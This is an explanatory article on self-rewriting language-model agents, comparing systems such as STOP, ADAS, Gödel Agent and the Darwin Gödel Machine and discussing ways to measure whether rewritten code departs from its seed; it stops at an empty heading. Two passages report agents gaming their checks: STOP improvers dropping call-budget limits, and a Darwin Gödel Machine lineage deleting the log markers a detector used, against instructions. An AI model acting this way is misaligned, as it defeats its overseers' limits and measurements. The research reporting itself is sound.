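# Self-rewriting language-model agents and why their code often stays close to its starting template

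## What does it mean for a language-model agent to rewrite itself?

A self-rewriting agent is software that uses a language model to change its own program. The agent attempts a set of tasks, a language model reviews the results and edits the program, and the new version is kept or discarded based on tests. Then the cycle repeats. The first version is a short program that people wrote, and later versions often resemble it even though nothing in the setup requires them to.

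### Model, scaffold and seed

A language model takes in text and returns text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it returns, and the model by itself retains nothing between calls. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called just once. A tool is any operation that the surrounding program carries out at the model's request, such as running a command or opening a file. Everything around the model is the scaffold, which many authors call the harness. It includes the standing instructions, the tools, any stored notes, the code that connects them and the rule for stopping.

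A very small agent looks like this:

```
INSTRUCTIONS = "Solve the task. You may run shell commands."

def agent(task):
    history = [INSTRUCTIONS, task]
    repeat at most 50 times:
        reply = model(history)
        if reply contains no command:
            return reply
        result = run_in_shell(reply.command)
        history = history + [reply, result]
```

Each pass through the loop sends the whole history to the model. If the reply contains a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the history, so the model can use it on the next call. Otherwise, the program treats the reply as the final answer and stops. Everything except the call to `model` is scaffold.

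A working agent can be very small. In mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold used in the benchmark *ProgramBench* (2026), the model issues one shell command per turn and the program executes it directly, with no purpose-built tools. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started its self-rewriting system from an agent with a shell, a crude file editor and a single entry function. This starting program, called the seed, was deliberately simple so that any later gain would be easy to see. In this system, as in most systems of its kind, the language model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same while the scaffold changes.

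### One round of self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a convenient example of a round, since its steps are easy to tell apart.

The agent first runs on tasks with a known test of success. For a coding agent, these might be bug reports from real software projects, each with hidden tests that a correct fix will pass. The tests and the scoring together form the evaluator. Each attempt leaves a log of the model's commands and their output.

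Next, a model examines the log of a failed attempt and proposes a change to the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a separate model, OpenAI's o1, for this step and gave it the agent's code, the log, the failed repair and the hidden tests with their results. They asked it for one improvement that was not specific to a single project. For example, the seed's file editor could only overwrite whole files, and the process produced an editor that replaces a chosen string.

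The agent then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task, except that the code to repair is a copy of its own. The editor is whatever writes the change, which here is the agent itself. The term refers to this role, not to the file tool. The editor's output is a new program, called the child.

The evaluator then tests the child. Because testing is expensive, Zhang, Hu and colleagues did it in stages. They used ten tasks to check that the child could still edit code, fifty more if it could, and, on one benchmark, a larger set of 200 for the strongest candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every child that compiles and can still edit code, even if its score has dropped, whereas a stricter rule would keep only a child that beats its parent. In one experiment, 51.3% of the children could still edit code. The children that are kept go into an archive of versions, any of which can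 be the starting point for a later round. The chain of parents from the seed to a given version is called its lineage.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, compress the round into a formula. If A<sub>t</sub> is the agent after t rounds, then

A<sub>t+1</sub> = R(A<sub>t</sub>, F(P(A<sub>t</sub>)))

where P produces a candidate, F returns the candidate together with feedback on it, and R uses both, along with the current agent, to determine what the next round starts from. The formula is almost empty, but it does keep apart three places where something could hold a design still. P may never propose a different design. F may score it badly. Or R may throw it away.

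### What the agent can rewrite

A language-model agent can rewrite itself in quite different ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) represents an agent as a pair, the model's weights and the scaffold, and classifies work in the field by which of the two changes. When asking how far an agent's form changes, it helps to divide the scaffold further, into text and code.

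The lightest changes are to text procedures, meaning the instructions, stored notes and written routines that the model receives along with a task. Zhou and colleagues describe a system called GEPA that uses records of past runs to propose revised instructions and tests them before keeping any. The next level is the scaffold code, meaning the loop, the tools and the order of steps. The deepest changes are to the weights. SEAL, another system in the same survey, has a model generate its own training material and then fine-tunes the model on it.

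Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to undo than weight changes, which are costly and alter the model's behaviour throughout. Cost is a large part of why the weights usually stay frozen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out of their experiments because of the computation it would take.

Text and code are not as separate as the scheme suggests, because prompts often sit in the same files as the program and one edit can change both. But changing the text has a different effect from changing the code. Adding "always write a test first" to `INSTRUCTIONS` in the small agent above changes what the model receives, and the model may or may not comply. If a line that runs the tests is added before `return`, the tests run whatever the model replies. Only a code edit can remove or replace the loop.

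### Who does the rewriting

In many systems called self-improving, one agent improves another. Zhou and colleagues distinguish "self" updates, which the agent being improved produces, from "teacher" updates, which a separate role produces, and "joint" updates, which combine the two. ADAS, an earlier system, is a clear example of teacher updates. A fixed agent repeatedly designs and scores other agents, but its own code never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine counts as joint in this scheme because an outside diagnosis guides the agent's edit.

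A self-rewriting agent can use one model to edit its code and another to solve tasks. In their experiments on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several programming languages, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the changes and OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. Both jobs used the same scaffold. Such an agent edits itself in the sense that the code directing the edit is also the code being edited.

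That overlap is what makes the process recursive. The defining question, in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. A program that tunes its answers for a thousand rounds under the same fixed procedure has not met this condition, however good the answers get. If the agent instead improves its file editor, and then uses that editor to make the next change to its own code, it has. (Some writers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" more broadly. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* the full version means AI systems that build their own successors, models included.)

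*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that getting better at tasks is different from getting better at making improvements. The two roughly coincide in coding, because changing an agent's program is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives poetry as a contrast, since an agent that learned to write better poems would not thereby get better at modifying its code. One could add a second agent to improve the first, but the second agent's design would be fixed, and adding a third to improve the second would leave the third fixed. *Hyperagents* instead puts the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one editable program, called a hyperagent.

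There is some evidence that agents improve more when the code that does the editing can also change. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the seed agent as the editor and let only its offspring change, the best agent scored 39.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 50.0% for the full system. On Polyglot, the scores were 28.0% and 38.0%. Each condition has only one score per benchmark, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is consistent with a finding by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who took the half of an evolved agent that makes changes and applied it to a new task, grading mathematics solutions. That half accounted for nearly all of the benefit that carried over. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used frozen models and a fixed evaluation, and they do not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

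In the formula, these agents rewrite part of P, while the tests in F and the rule in R mostly stay as people wrote them.

### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that improves its own design is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it through I. J. Good's 1960s speculation about an "intelligence explosion" and EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own rules of thumb but relied heavily on its user to prune the bad ones. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed the theoretical model behind present systems and gave the Darwin Gödel Machine its name.

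A Gödel machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment by any ordinary method and another that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know of the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward expected over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher works through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. When it finds a valid proof that carrying out the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

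If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so a proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the code alone must also show that it is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes from this that each change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. The proof must also cover the change's effect on all the later changes it influences. One proof therefore covers every level of self-improvement, which avoids a regress in which each improver needs another to improve it.

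However, the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove is worthwhile. Some improvements cannot be proved even in principle, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. A real machine with limited time will miss many more. As an example of an easy case, Schmidhuber describes making one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast, which is plainly worth the short time it takes to install.

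Zhang, Hu and colleagues call it "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes to a language-model agent will improve it. For example, extra tools should help a coding agent, but whether they do depends on the task and how the model was trained, and a testing tool built for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms for how the model responds to a new tool, which nobody has, so current systems build the modified agent and measure its performance.

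Testing allows changes that nobody could justify in advance, but it doesn't guarantee that they are improvements. The evaluator compares only existing versions on a sample of tasks, and the model's randomness adds noise to the results. The system can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though better designs exist. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give this risk as their reason for keeping an archive of agents instead of only the latest or best one.

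### Why would the code stay close to its seed?

On paper these agents have enormous freedom. They write Python, a language that can express any computable process, and a hyperagent may edit every line of its program. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, adds an argument from ceilings. The fixed parts of an agent cap what it can eventually achieve, so making one of them editable can only raise the cap, because the agent could always set that part back to how it was. (He allows that the dynamics of learning may get in the way.)

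The small agent above could be rewritten in two ways. The first adds a second tool and shortens the history when it grows too long. The second replaces the loop with code that requests twenty complete solutions from the model at once, runs tests on each, and returns the one that passes the most. Both rewrites are valid Python and only a few lines long. If rewritten agents keep turning out like the first, the reason cannot be a limit on what Python can express.

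A programming language can express many programs that a model editing its own code is unlikely to write. The model may tend to produce certain forms whatever the task. It also has the existing code in its context when it writes. The selection rule may favour small changes that work at once over large ones that would need several rounds of repair, and some parts of the system that the agent cannot change may only work with programs with a certain structure. These explanations can all be true at once, and they are hard to separate by looking at the finished code.

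Staying close to the starting template is not in itself a fault. Schmidhuber expected something similar even of his ideal machine. He thought limited rewrites would often be easier to prove useful than total ones, and that in many cases the machine would speed up parts of its proof searcher and leave the rest unchanged. A loop around a model and a shell may simply be a good way to fix software. "Lock-in" is a stronger description. It means that an agent keeps making small adjustments within one design although others are open to it, so using the term requires evidence that they were open. Calling the result a failure also requires evidence that a different design within the agent's reach does better at the same cost.

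## How do the main systems rewrite their own code?

The designs an agent can reach depend on what its builders let it edit and how they decide which edits to keep. Five systems from 2023 to 2025 made these choices differently, and most later work builds on one of them. All five leave the language model's weights unchanged.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023)

The earliest of the five improves programs, including itself. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short seed program that they called an improver. In outline it does this:

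```
def improve(solution, score, model):
    candidates = model("Improve this code: " + solution
                       + "Its score comes from: " + score.description)
    return the candidate with the highest score
```

Nothing in this program depends on what the code is for, so the improver can also work on its own source. That requires a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average result that an improver gets on a set of practice tasks, which they called the meta-utility:

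û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks (u, s) in D

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, and each task in the set D consists of a scoring function u and a starting solution s. One round of self-improvement is then

I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L)

In words, the current improver receives its own code as the thing to improve and returns its successor.

The model can rewrite any part of the improver, including the line that picks the winning candidate. After ten rounds, one improver kept the three best solutions instead of one, and adjusted how varied its samples were based on what had recently worked. The meta-utility and the outer loop stay fixed. The loop installs whatever the current improver returns without separately checking that it is better than the old one, so a bad rewrite can make the next rewrite worse.

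Zelikman and colleagues used a puzzle called learning parity with noise as their main test. A program gets strings of ten bits, each with a label that records whether a hidden subset of the bits adds up to an odd or an even number. Some labels are wrong, and the program must label new strings. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. With the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, the average fell, and only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. Zelikman and colleagues also tried one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five other tasks, and it beat the seed on all of them. On random 3-SAT, where a program must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a variant of the quadratic assignment problem, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

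The project also showed that a self-rewriting program can remove limits placed in its editable code. At first, the seed's prompt contained the budget for model calls. Later versions often dropped those lines, supposedly to simplify the program, and the improver selected versions that ignored the budget because they scored better. Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could not edit.

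### Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024)

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 as a "meta agent" that programs other agents. The meta agent itself stays fixed while the agents it writes vary. It works within a framework of under 100 lines, which provides functions for calling a model and formatting prompts, and writes a single function, `forward`, that takes a question and returns an answer.

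This system (usually shortened to ADAS) starts from an archive of agents that people designed, rather than one seed program. For ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, the archive held five agents. One reasons step by step (chain of thought), another takes a vote among several such answers, a third criticises and revises its own answer, a fourth stages a debate between models, and the fifth combines deliberately varied answers.

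In each round, the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes the code for it. It reviews the proposal twice for novelty and gets up to five attempts to repair errors. The new agent then joins the archive with its score, even if the score is low. The meta agent writes each function from scratch after reading the earlier designs, whereas the later coding agents edit a copy of a parent.

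The searches lasted 25 rounds on ARC and 30 on each of four question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on GPT-3.5. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the best agent scored 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best human design. On the reading test DROP, the corresponding scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The leads were three to four points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for those questions, which no arrangement of calls to the model could supply.

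Hu and colleagues emphasized the freedom that Python allows, but their search on ARC produced more familiar designs. By the third round, it had found an agent that generates several step-by-step answers, refines them and combines the best. All three techniques were already in the starting archive, and later designs tended to reuse the same pattern.

### Gödel Agent (2024)

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, objected that a fixed meta agent builds human assumptions into the search. Their agent may change both its method for solving tasks, π, and its method for improving, I:

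π<sub>t+1</sub>, I<sub>t+1</sub> = I<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>t</sub>, I<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>, g)

where r<sub>t</sub> is the latest score and g is a goal in plain language. In ADAS, the corresponding I has no subscript, because it never changes.

The seed has a chain-of-thought prompt for solving tasks and four basic actions: reading its own code, testing its current method, replacing code, and calling its improvement routine again. The agent replaces code while the program is running by monkey patching, which means overwriting one of the program's own functions in memory. An ordinary loop would keep running its old code after being replaced, so Yin and colleagues wrote the main routine as a function that calls itself, and each new call runs the new code.

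A change takes effect as soon as the agent writes it, with no archive and no separate approval step, although the agent can test its new method and undo a change that made things worse. In 100 trials on MGSM, performance dropped temporarily in 92% and ended below the starting method in 14%. In 4% the agent stopped running, usually because it had broken its own improvement routine. Being able to edit that routine makes this system more flexible than ADAS, but mistakes there are the hardest to recover from.

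With GPT-3.5 answering the questions, the final agents scored 64.2% on MGSM and came within about 1.5 points of the published ADAS results on the other three benchmarks. Without restrictions, the MGSM score rose to 90.6%, but Yin and colleagues attribute most of that gain to agents that called stronger models such as GPT-4o.

One run abandoned its starting method completely. The task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve how it prompted the model, the agent switched to a conventional search program and solved every puzzle. In several other runs, the agent kept refining the prompts and added checks written in code.

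### A Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025)

The earlier systems worked on puzzles and exam questions. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built a general coding agent and had it work on its own repository. They argue that Gödel Agent does not belong in the same class because its special-purpose tools change only small parts of the running program.

The seed agent is elaborate. It can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, read statistics on earlier versions, and delegate work to three sub-agents for coding, general problem-solving and reasoning. A separate overseer model checks in every 30 seconds by default and can send a warning or cancel a sub-agent that is stuck. The agent may edit all of this.

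Every version goes into an archive, but only the best so far acts as editor and as the base for the next version. "Best" refers to a utility with three parts:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The formula caps cost and time at those limits, and a run that times out gets half the total. Ten extra percentage points of accuracy are worth 0.05, the same as saving $2 or one minute per problem. An edit can therefore score higher by making the same design cheaper, without changing which problems it can solve.

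Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. Accuracy rose from 17% to 53% in round 14 on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that human reviewers checked for solvability. The rise was uneven, with accuracy at 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13. Because the best version remains the parent, a bad child uses up one round, but later rounds don't build on it.

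On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, the same run's score rose from 65% to 71%. A second experiment, on competition mathematics and GPQA, showed little gain. The main agent often just passed the question to its reasoning sub-agent, which ran OpenAI's o3-mini, a model already good at such questions. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's extra reasoning steps disrupted the model's own reasoning. Rewriting helped most where the seed agent was clumsy, such as in file editing, where it could only overwrite whole files.

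### The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025)

The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites a coding agent's repository, but it starts from a much simpler agent and chooses parents differently. Zhang and colleagues gave the starting agent only a bash tool and a basic edit tool, and the model decides at each step which to use.

In each round, the program first draws a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 diagnoses one of the parent's failures and writes a proposal as a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file against a software project. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then implements the proposal.

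The diagnosis prompt tells o1 not to force the use of a particular tool, because the agent already chooses well, and to modify an existing tool rather than add a new one where that is enough. It also rules out open-ended `while True` loops, which can hang the agent, names `forward()` as the central entry point, and specifies the two functions that each tool must have. These are sensible engineering rules, but they mean that people shaped the results through the prompt as well as the seed, and some of the advice directly favours keeping the existing structure.

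The child's results then determine how many tasks it is tested on. On SWE-bench Verified, it moves on to the full 200 tasks only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. On Polyglot, it must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach the larger set of 50. These later stages only measure the child more precisely, since a low score does not keep a working child out of the archive.

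An edit can also produce a high score by defeating the test. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they stopped the model from faking tool use, which means writing out a tool's supposed output without running the tool. One lineage got a perfect score after two edits by removing the log markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone.

#### How the program picks a parent

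Each agent in the archive has a weight, and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

weight = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the agent's score as a fraction, and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It equals one half when s = 0.5 and falls quickly below that. (An agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw.)

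An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of σ(0)/1 = 0.5. One that also solves half but has four working children gets 0.5/5 = 0.1, and one that solves 20% and has no children gets σ(−3), or about 0.047. If these three made up the whole archive, the program would choose them with probabilities of about 77%, 15% and 7%. The 20% agent would have a higher weight than a 50% agent only if the 50% agent had at least ten working children.

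Every imperfect agent keeps some chance of selection, so the search can return to a branch that looked poor. The best SWE-bench lineage included two versions that scored below their parents. Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + c) a "novelty bonus", but it depends on an agent's number of children, not on its code. A near-copy of the seed and a complete redesign get the same weight if their scores and numbers of children match. The rule spreads attempts across the archive without specifically rewarding new designs.

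#### What 80 rounds produced

Each run lasted 80 rounds, with one new agent per round. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, where o3-mini attempted the tasks, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50-task subset and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

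Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet replacing the original model, the SWE-bench seed scored 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%. The Polyglot agent's improvement transferred much less well. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent scored 33.3% against the seed's 32.0%, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 36.8% against 35.6%. These gains of just over one percentage point suggest that much of the Polyglot agent's improvement was specific to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues present both the SWE-bench and Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

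Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time (an ablation). Having the seed make every edit lowered the SWE-bench score by 11 points, to 39.0%. Removing the archive, so that each round had to start from the latest working version, lowered it by 27 points, to 23.0%. On Polyglot, the run without an archive ended at 14.0%, the same as the seed's starting score.

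A third variant kept the archive but always chose the highest scorer as parent, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot. Comparing its SWE-bench score with that of the run without an archive suggests that being able to return to a good version adds roughly 17 points, and comparing it with the full system suggests that sometimes choosing a parent other than the best adds roughly another 10. These are differences between single runs, although on Polyglot the full system's scores varied far less across three repeats than they differed from the score of any ablation.

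The ablations also come closest to a fair comparison of the founding systems, because they use the same seed, models and tasks throughout. The variant with a fixed editor reproduces the approach of ADAS, and the variant with greedy parent choice reproduces that of Robeyns and colleagues. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, conclude from the same figures that self-modification and a varied population both contribute, but they did not rerun the experiments, so their agreement adds no new evidence. The ablations also do not test whether o1's diagnoses helped, because every variant used them.

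### The five designs side by side

In all five systems, people wrote the seed, chose the tests and set up the outer loop. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Li and colleagues also list the archive procedure, the parent-selection rule and the sandbox among the parts that people kept fixed. The table shows how the rest of the work was divided.

| System | Seed | What the system may edit | Editor | How a change is accepted | Headline result |
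|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) | Short program that requests candidates and returns the best | The whole improver | The current improver | The improver picks the candidate with the highest meta-utility, which replaces it | Gains with GPT-4 on noisy parity, losses with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral |
| ADAS (2024) | Archive of human-designed agents | One `forward` function per new agent | A fixed GPT-4 agent | New agents join the archive with their scores, high or low | 53.4% on MGSM, against 39.0% for the best human design |
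| Gödel Agent (2024) | Chain-of-thought method and a routine for self-editing | Its running code, including the self-editing routine | The agent itself | Takes effect at once, and the agent may undo it | 64.2% on MGSM |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | Coding agent with three sub-agents and an overseer | Its whole codebase | The best version so far | All versions enter the archive, but only the one with the highest utility becomes a parent | 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks |
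| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Coding agent with a bash tool and an edit tool | Its own codebase, but not the archive or the parent rule | The sampled parent, following o1's diagnosis | The child must compile and still be able to edit code | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified |

In these systems, how much code an agent can edit varies independently of how strictly its changes are selected. Gödel Agent can change nearly everything and has no outside check on its changes. ADAS can change only one function and keeps even poor results. The Self-Improving Coding Agent can edit its whole codebase but builds only on the current best version, which favours edits that improve results within a single round. A large redesign that needs several rounds of repair has a better chance in the Darwin Gödel Machine, provided the first version of the redesign can still edit code.

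### Scores since 2025

Successors have reported much higher scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, reached 56.7% on SWE-Verified-60, a 60-task subset, using a different model from its predecessor's. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets the editor compare two task logs at once. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, and its best score on SWE-Verified-60 was 78.3%. The evolved scaffold reached 96.9% on Polyglot when transferred to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

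The rise from 50.0% to 56.7% to 78.3% does not show steady progress in self-rewriting, because much of the difference may come from the models. The newer Mendel run scored 50.8% on Polyglot before it had rewritten anything, while the Darwin run finished at 30.7% on the full benchmark.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) measures the model's effect more cleanly by running one starting scaffold with two models on the same 145 Polyglot tasks. The scaffold solved 22.0% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 57.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 35-point gap is several times larger than any gain the paper's search made by rewriting the scaffold. The best search method, which ranks proposed edits before running them, raised the two scores to 28.4% and 65.2%, respectively.

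The choice of tasks also affects these comparisons. On 60 tasks, a score near 57% has a standard error of about six points, so the gap between the Darwin and Huxley results could be due to chance even if both systems had been tested with the same model and tasks. Scores on a small subset also overstate an agent's ability when the same tasks were used to select it. The best Darwin agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the seed scored about 14% on both. Liu and colleagues' comparison chart shows one result from a 60-task subset of Polyglot next to others from all 225 tasks.

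Even the rules for running the same benchmark can differ. Polyglot's public leaderboard allows a second attempt after the agent sees the hidden test results once. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt and never showed the agent those results.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, especially when the final tasks were not used in the search. Darzi and colleagues used separate tasks for the final scores and gave each method the same number of test runs. Agents found with the Huxley rule for choosing parents scored 3.7 to 6.6 points higher than the starting scaffold, depending on the model and the benchmark. That scaffold was only a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, tests it and retries once, so a more elaborate agent might have gained more. Still, the gain was much smaller than the 30-point rise that made the Darwin Gödel Machine well known.

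## How can one tell whether new code has left its template?

A benchmark score measures how many tasks an agent solves, so a higher score does not show whether the agent's design has changed. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) alternated between rewriting a coding agent's scaffold and training its model. The starting agent solved 61.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The rewritten scaffold with the original model solved 64.5%, and the original scaffold with the trained model solved 64.4%. These scores are nearly identical, though only the first agent had new code.

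An agent can improve a lot while keeping its main loop. When Anthropic's Opus 4.8 proposed the scaffold changes, the combined process reached 71.6%. The final scaffold inherits the seed's agent class and overrides only `step()`. The new version warns the model when time or steps are running out, sends back an empty submission once, asks the model to check function names before submitting, and substitutes the recorded file changes if a patch does not apply. The agent still queries the model and runs its command, as the seed did.

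Counting changed lines has the opposite problem, because it can make a small design change look large. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) compared 137 scaffolds that their system had evolved for writing secure web applications, giving each pair a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (nothing in common). The average distance was 0.433 for whole lines and 0.417 for short runs of tokens, the words and symbols that make up code. For fragments of the syntax tree, which records how statements nest, it was only 0.162. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the textual difference is cosmetic.

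That is plausible, since rewording a long prompt changes many tokens but no control flow. But the gap between the numbers probably makes the effect look larger than it is. Python has few kinds of statement, so even unrelated programs share many tree fragments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reference value to compare their measures against.

### Measures of the code

It helps to decide first which part of the system counts. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's architecture, such as its loop and workflow, from its assets, such as its memory, skills and tools. Leaving a template mostly means changing the architecture. An agent can collect hundreds of lines of advice in its memory and still run the same loop.

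**Token edit distance** is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one program into another. Researchers often divide it by program length to get a value between 0 and 1. It works for any language, but it depends heavily on wording and size. Renaming a variable throughout a long file produces a large distance, while replacing an agent's loop with twenty parallel requests may produce a small one because it may take only a few lines. Yu and colleagues note a similar problem with their own distances, since adding a big file of skills moves a scaffold further from its parent than rewriting the main loop does.

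A **skeleton** is a program's control structure with its specific actions and values blanked out. Each program has one skeleton, which many programs can share. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, used skeletons to study small programs that steer an agent around a grid. A language model edited these programs repeatedly, with no scoring or selection.

**Cumulative counts** record how many distinct programs and how many distinct skeletons a chain of edits has produced so far. If the program count keeps rising while the skeleton count stays flat, the edits are changing details within a fixed structure. Gurkan and colleagues found this pattern in most of their chains. A low count could also mean that the language allows few programs, so they compared their chains with random edits to the same starting programs.

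These counts are harder to use on a full scaffold because nearly every version differs from the others somewhere, so someone has to decide how close two versions must be to count as the same. Yu and colleagues found 112 distinct designs among their 137 scaffolds with a threshold of 0.001, 30 with 0.01, and 9 with 0.05.

**Embedding similarity** uses a model to turn each program into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and then compares the lists. It can match two differently worded versions of one idea, which token distance would place far apart. But the result depends on the embedding model, and two programs can score as highly similar because they share a structure or merely because they share a subject. Gurkan and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

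### A worked example

Here is a small program in the grid-world language of *Mutation Without Variation*, adapted from one that Gurkan and colleagues print:

```
PROGN(IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD),
      WHILE(NOT(IS_EMPTY(FORWARD)), TURN_RIGHT))
```

`PROGN` runs two statements in order. The first turns the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves it forward. The second keeps turning the agent right until it faces an empty cell or the loop reaches its built-in limit.

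To get the skeleton, replace each action with `ACTION`, each direction with `DIR`, each test of a cell with `PRED` and each logical operator with `BOOL`. `IF`, `WHILE`, `PROGN` and the nesting stay as they are:

```
PROGN(IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION),
      WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION))
```

Suppose an editor makes four changes, each to the result of the previous one. The distances in the table count only the names in the program, not brackets or commas.

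| Step | Edit | Distance from previous program | Distance from seed | Distinct programs so far | Distinct skeletons so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the seed) | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | In the `IF`, `TURN_LEFT` becomes `TURN_RIGHT` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | `IS_WALL` becomes `IS_HAZARD` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | `MOVE_FORWARD` becomes `WHILE(IS_EMPTY(FORWARD), MOVE_FORWARD)` | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
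| 4 | The editor undoes step 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The first two edits create new programs with the old skeleton. Step 3 puts a loop inside the `IF`, which gives a new skeleton:

```
PROGN(IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, WHILE(PRED(DIR), ACTION)),
      WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION))
```

Step 4 returns to the program from step 2, so neither count rises. The chain has now visited two skeletons but ended on the seed's. Cumulative counts show how widely a chain has explored, but finding where it finished requires a separate comparison with the seed. The distance from the previous program can also mislead, because a chain that alternates between two programs changes at every step but never reaches a third.

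Comparing skeletons can also miss a change in behaviour or suggest one that didn't happen. Swapping the two actions in the original `IF` leaves the skeleton intact, but the agent then tries to walk into walls and turns left when the way is clear. If the editor also puts `NOT` around the test, the agent behaves exactly as it did at first, but the program has a new skeleton.

Language-model agents add another difficulty because their instructions are text. A skeleton would blank out a prompt that tells the model to write three plans and compare them, even though that prompt may change how the agent works. Some scaffolds also decide part of their structure while running. One such scaffold in *Harmony Harness* planned seven differently shaped workflows over 28 tasks, but every measure of its source code counts it as one design.

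### Measures of behaviour

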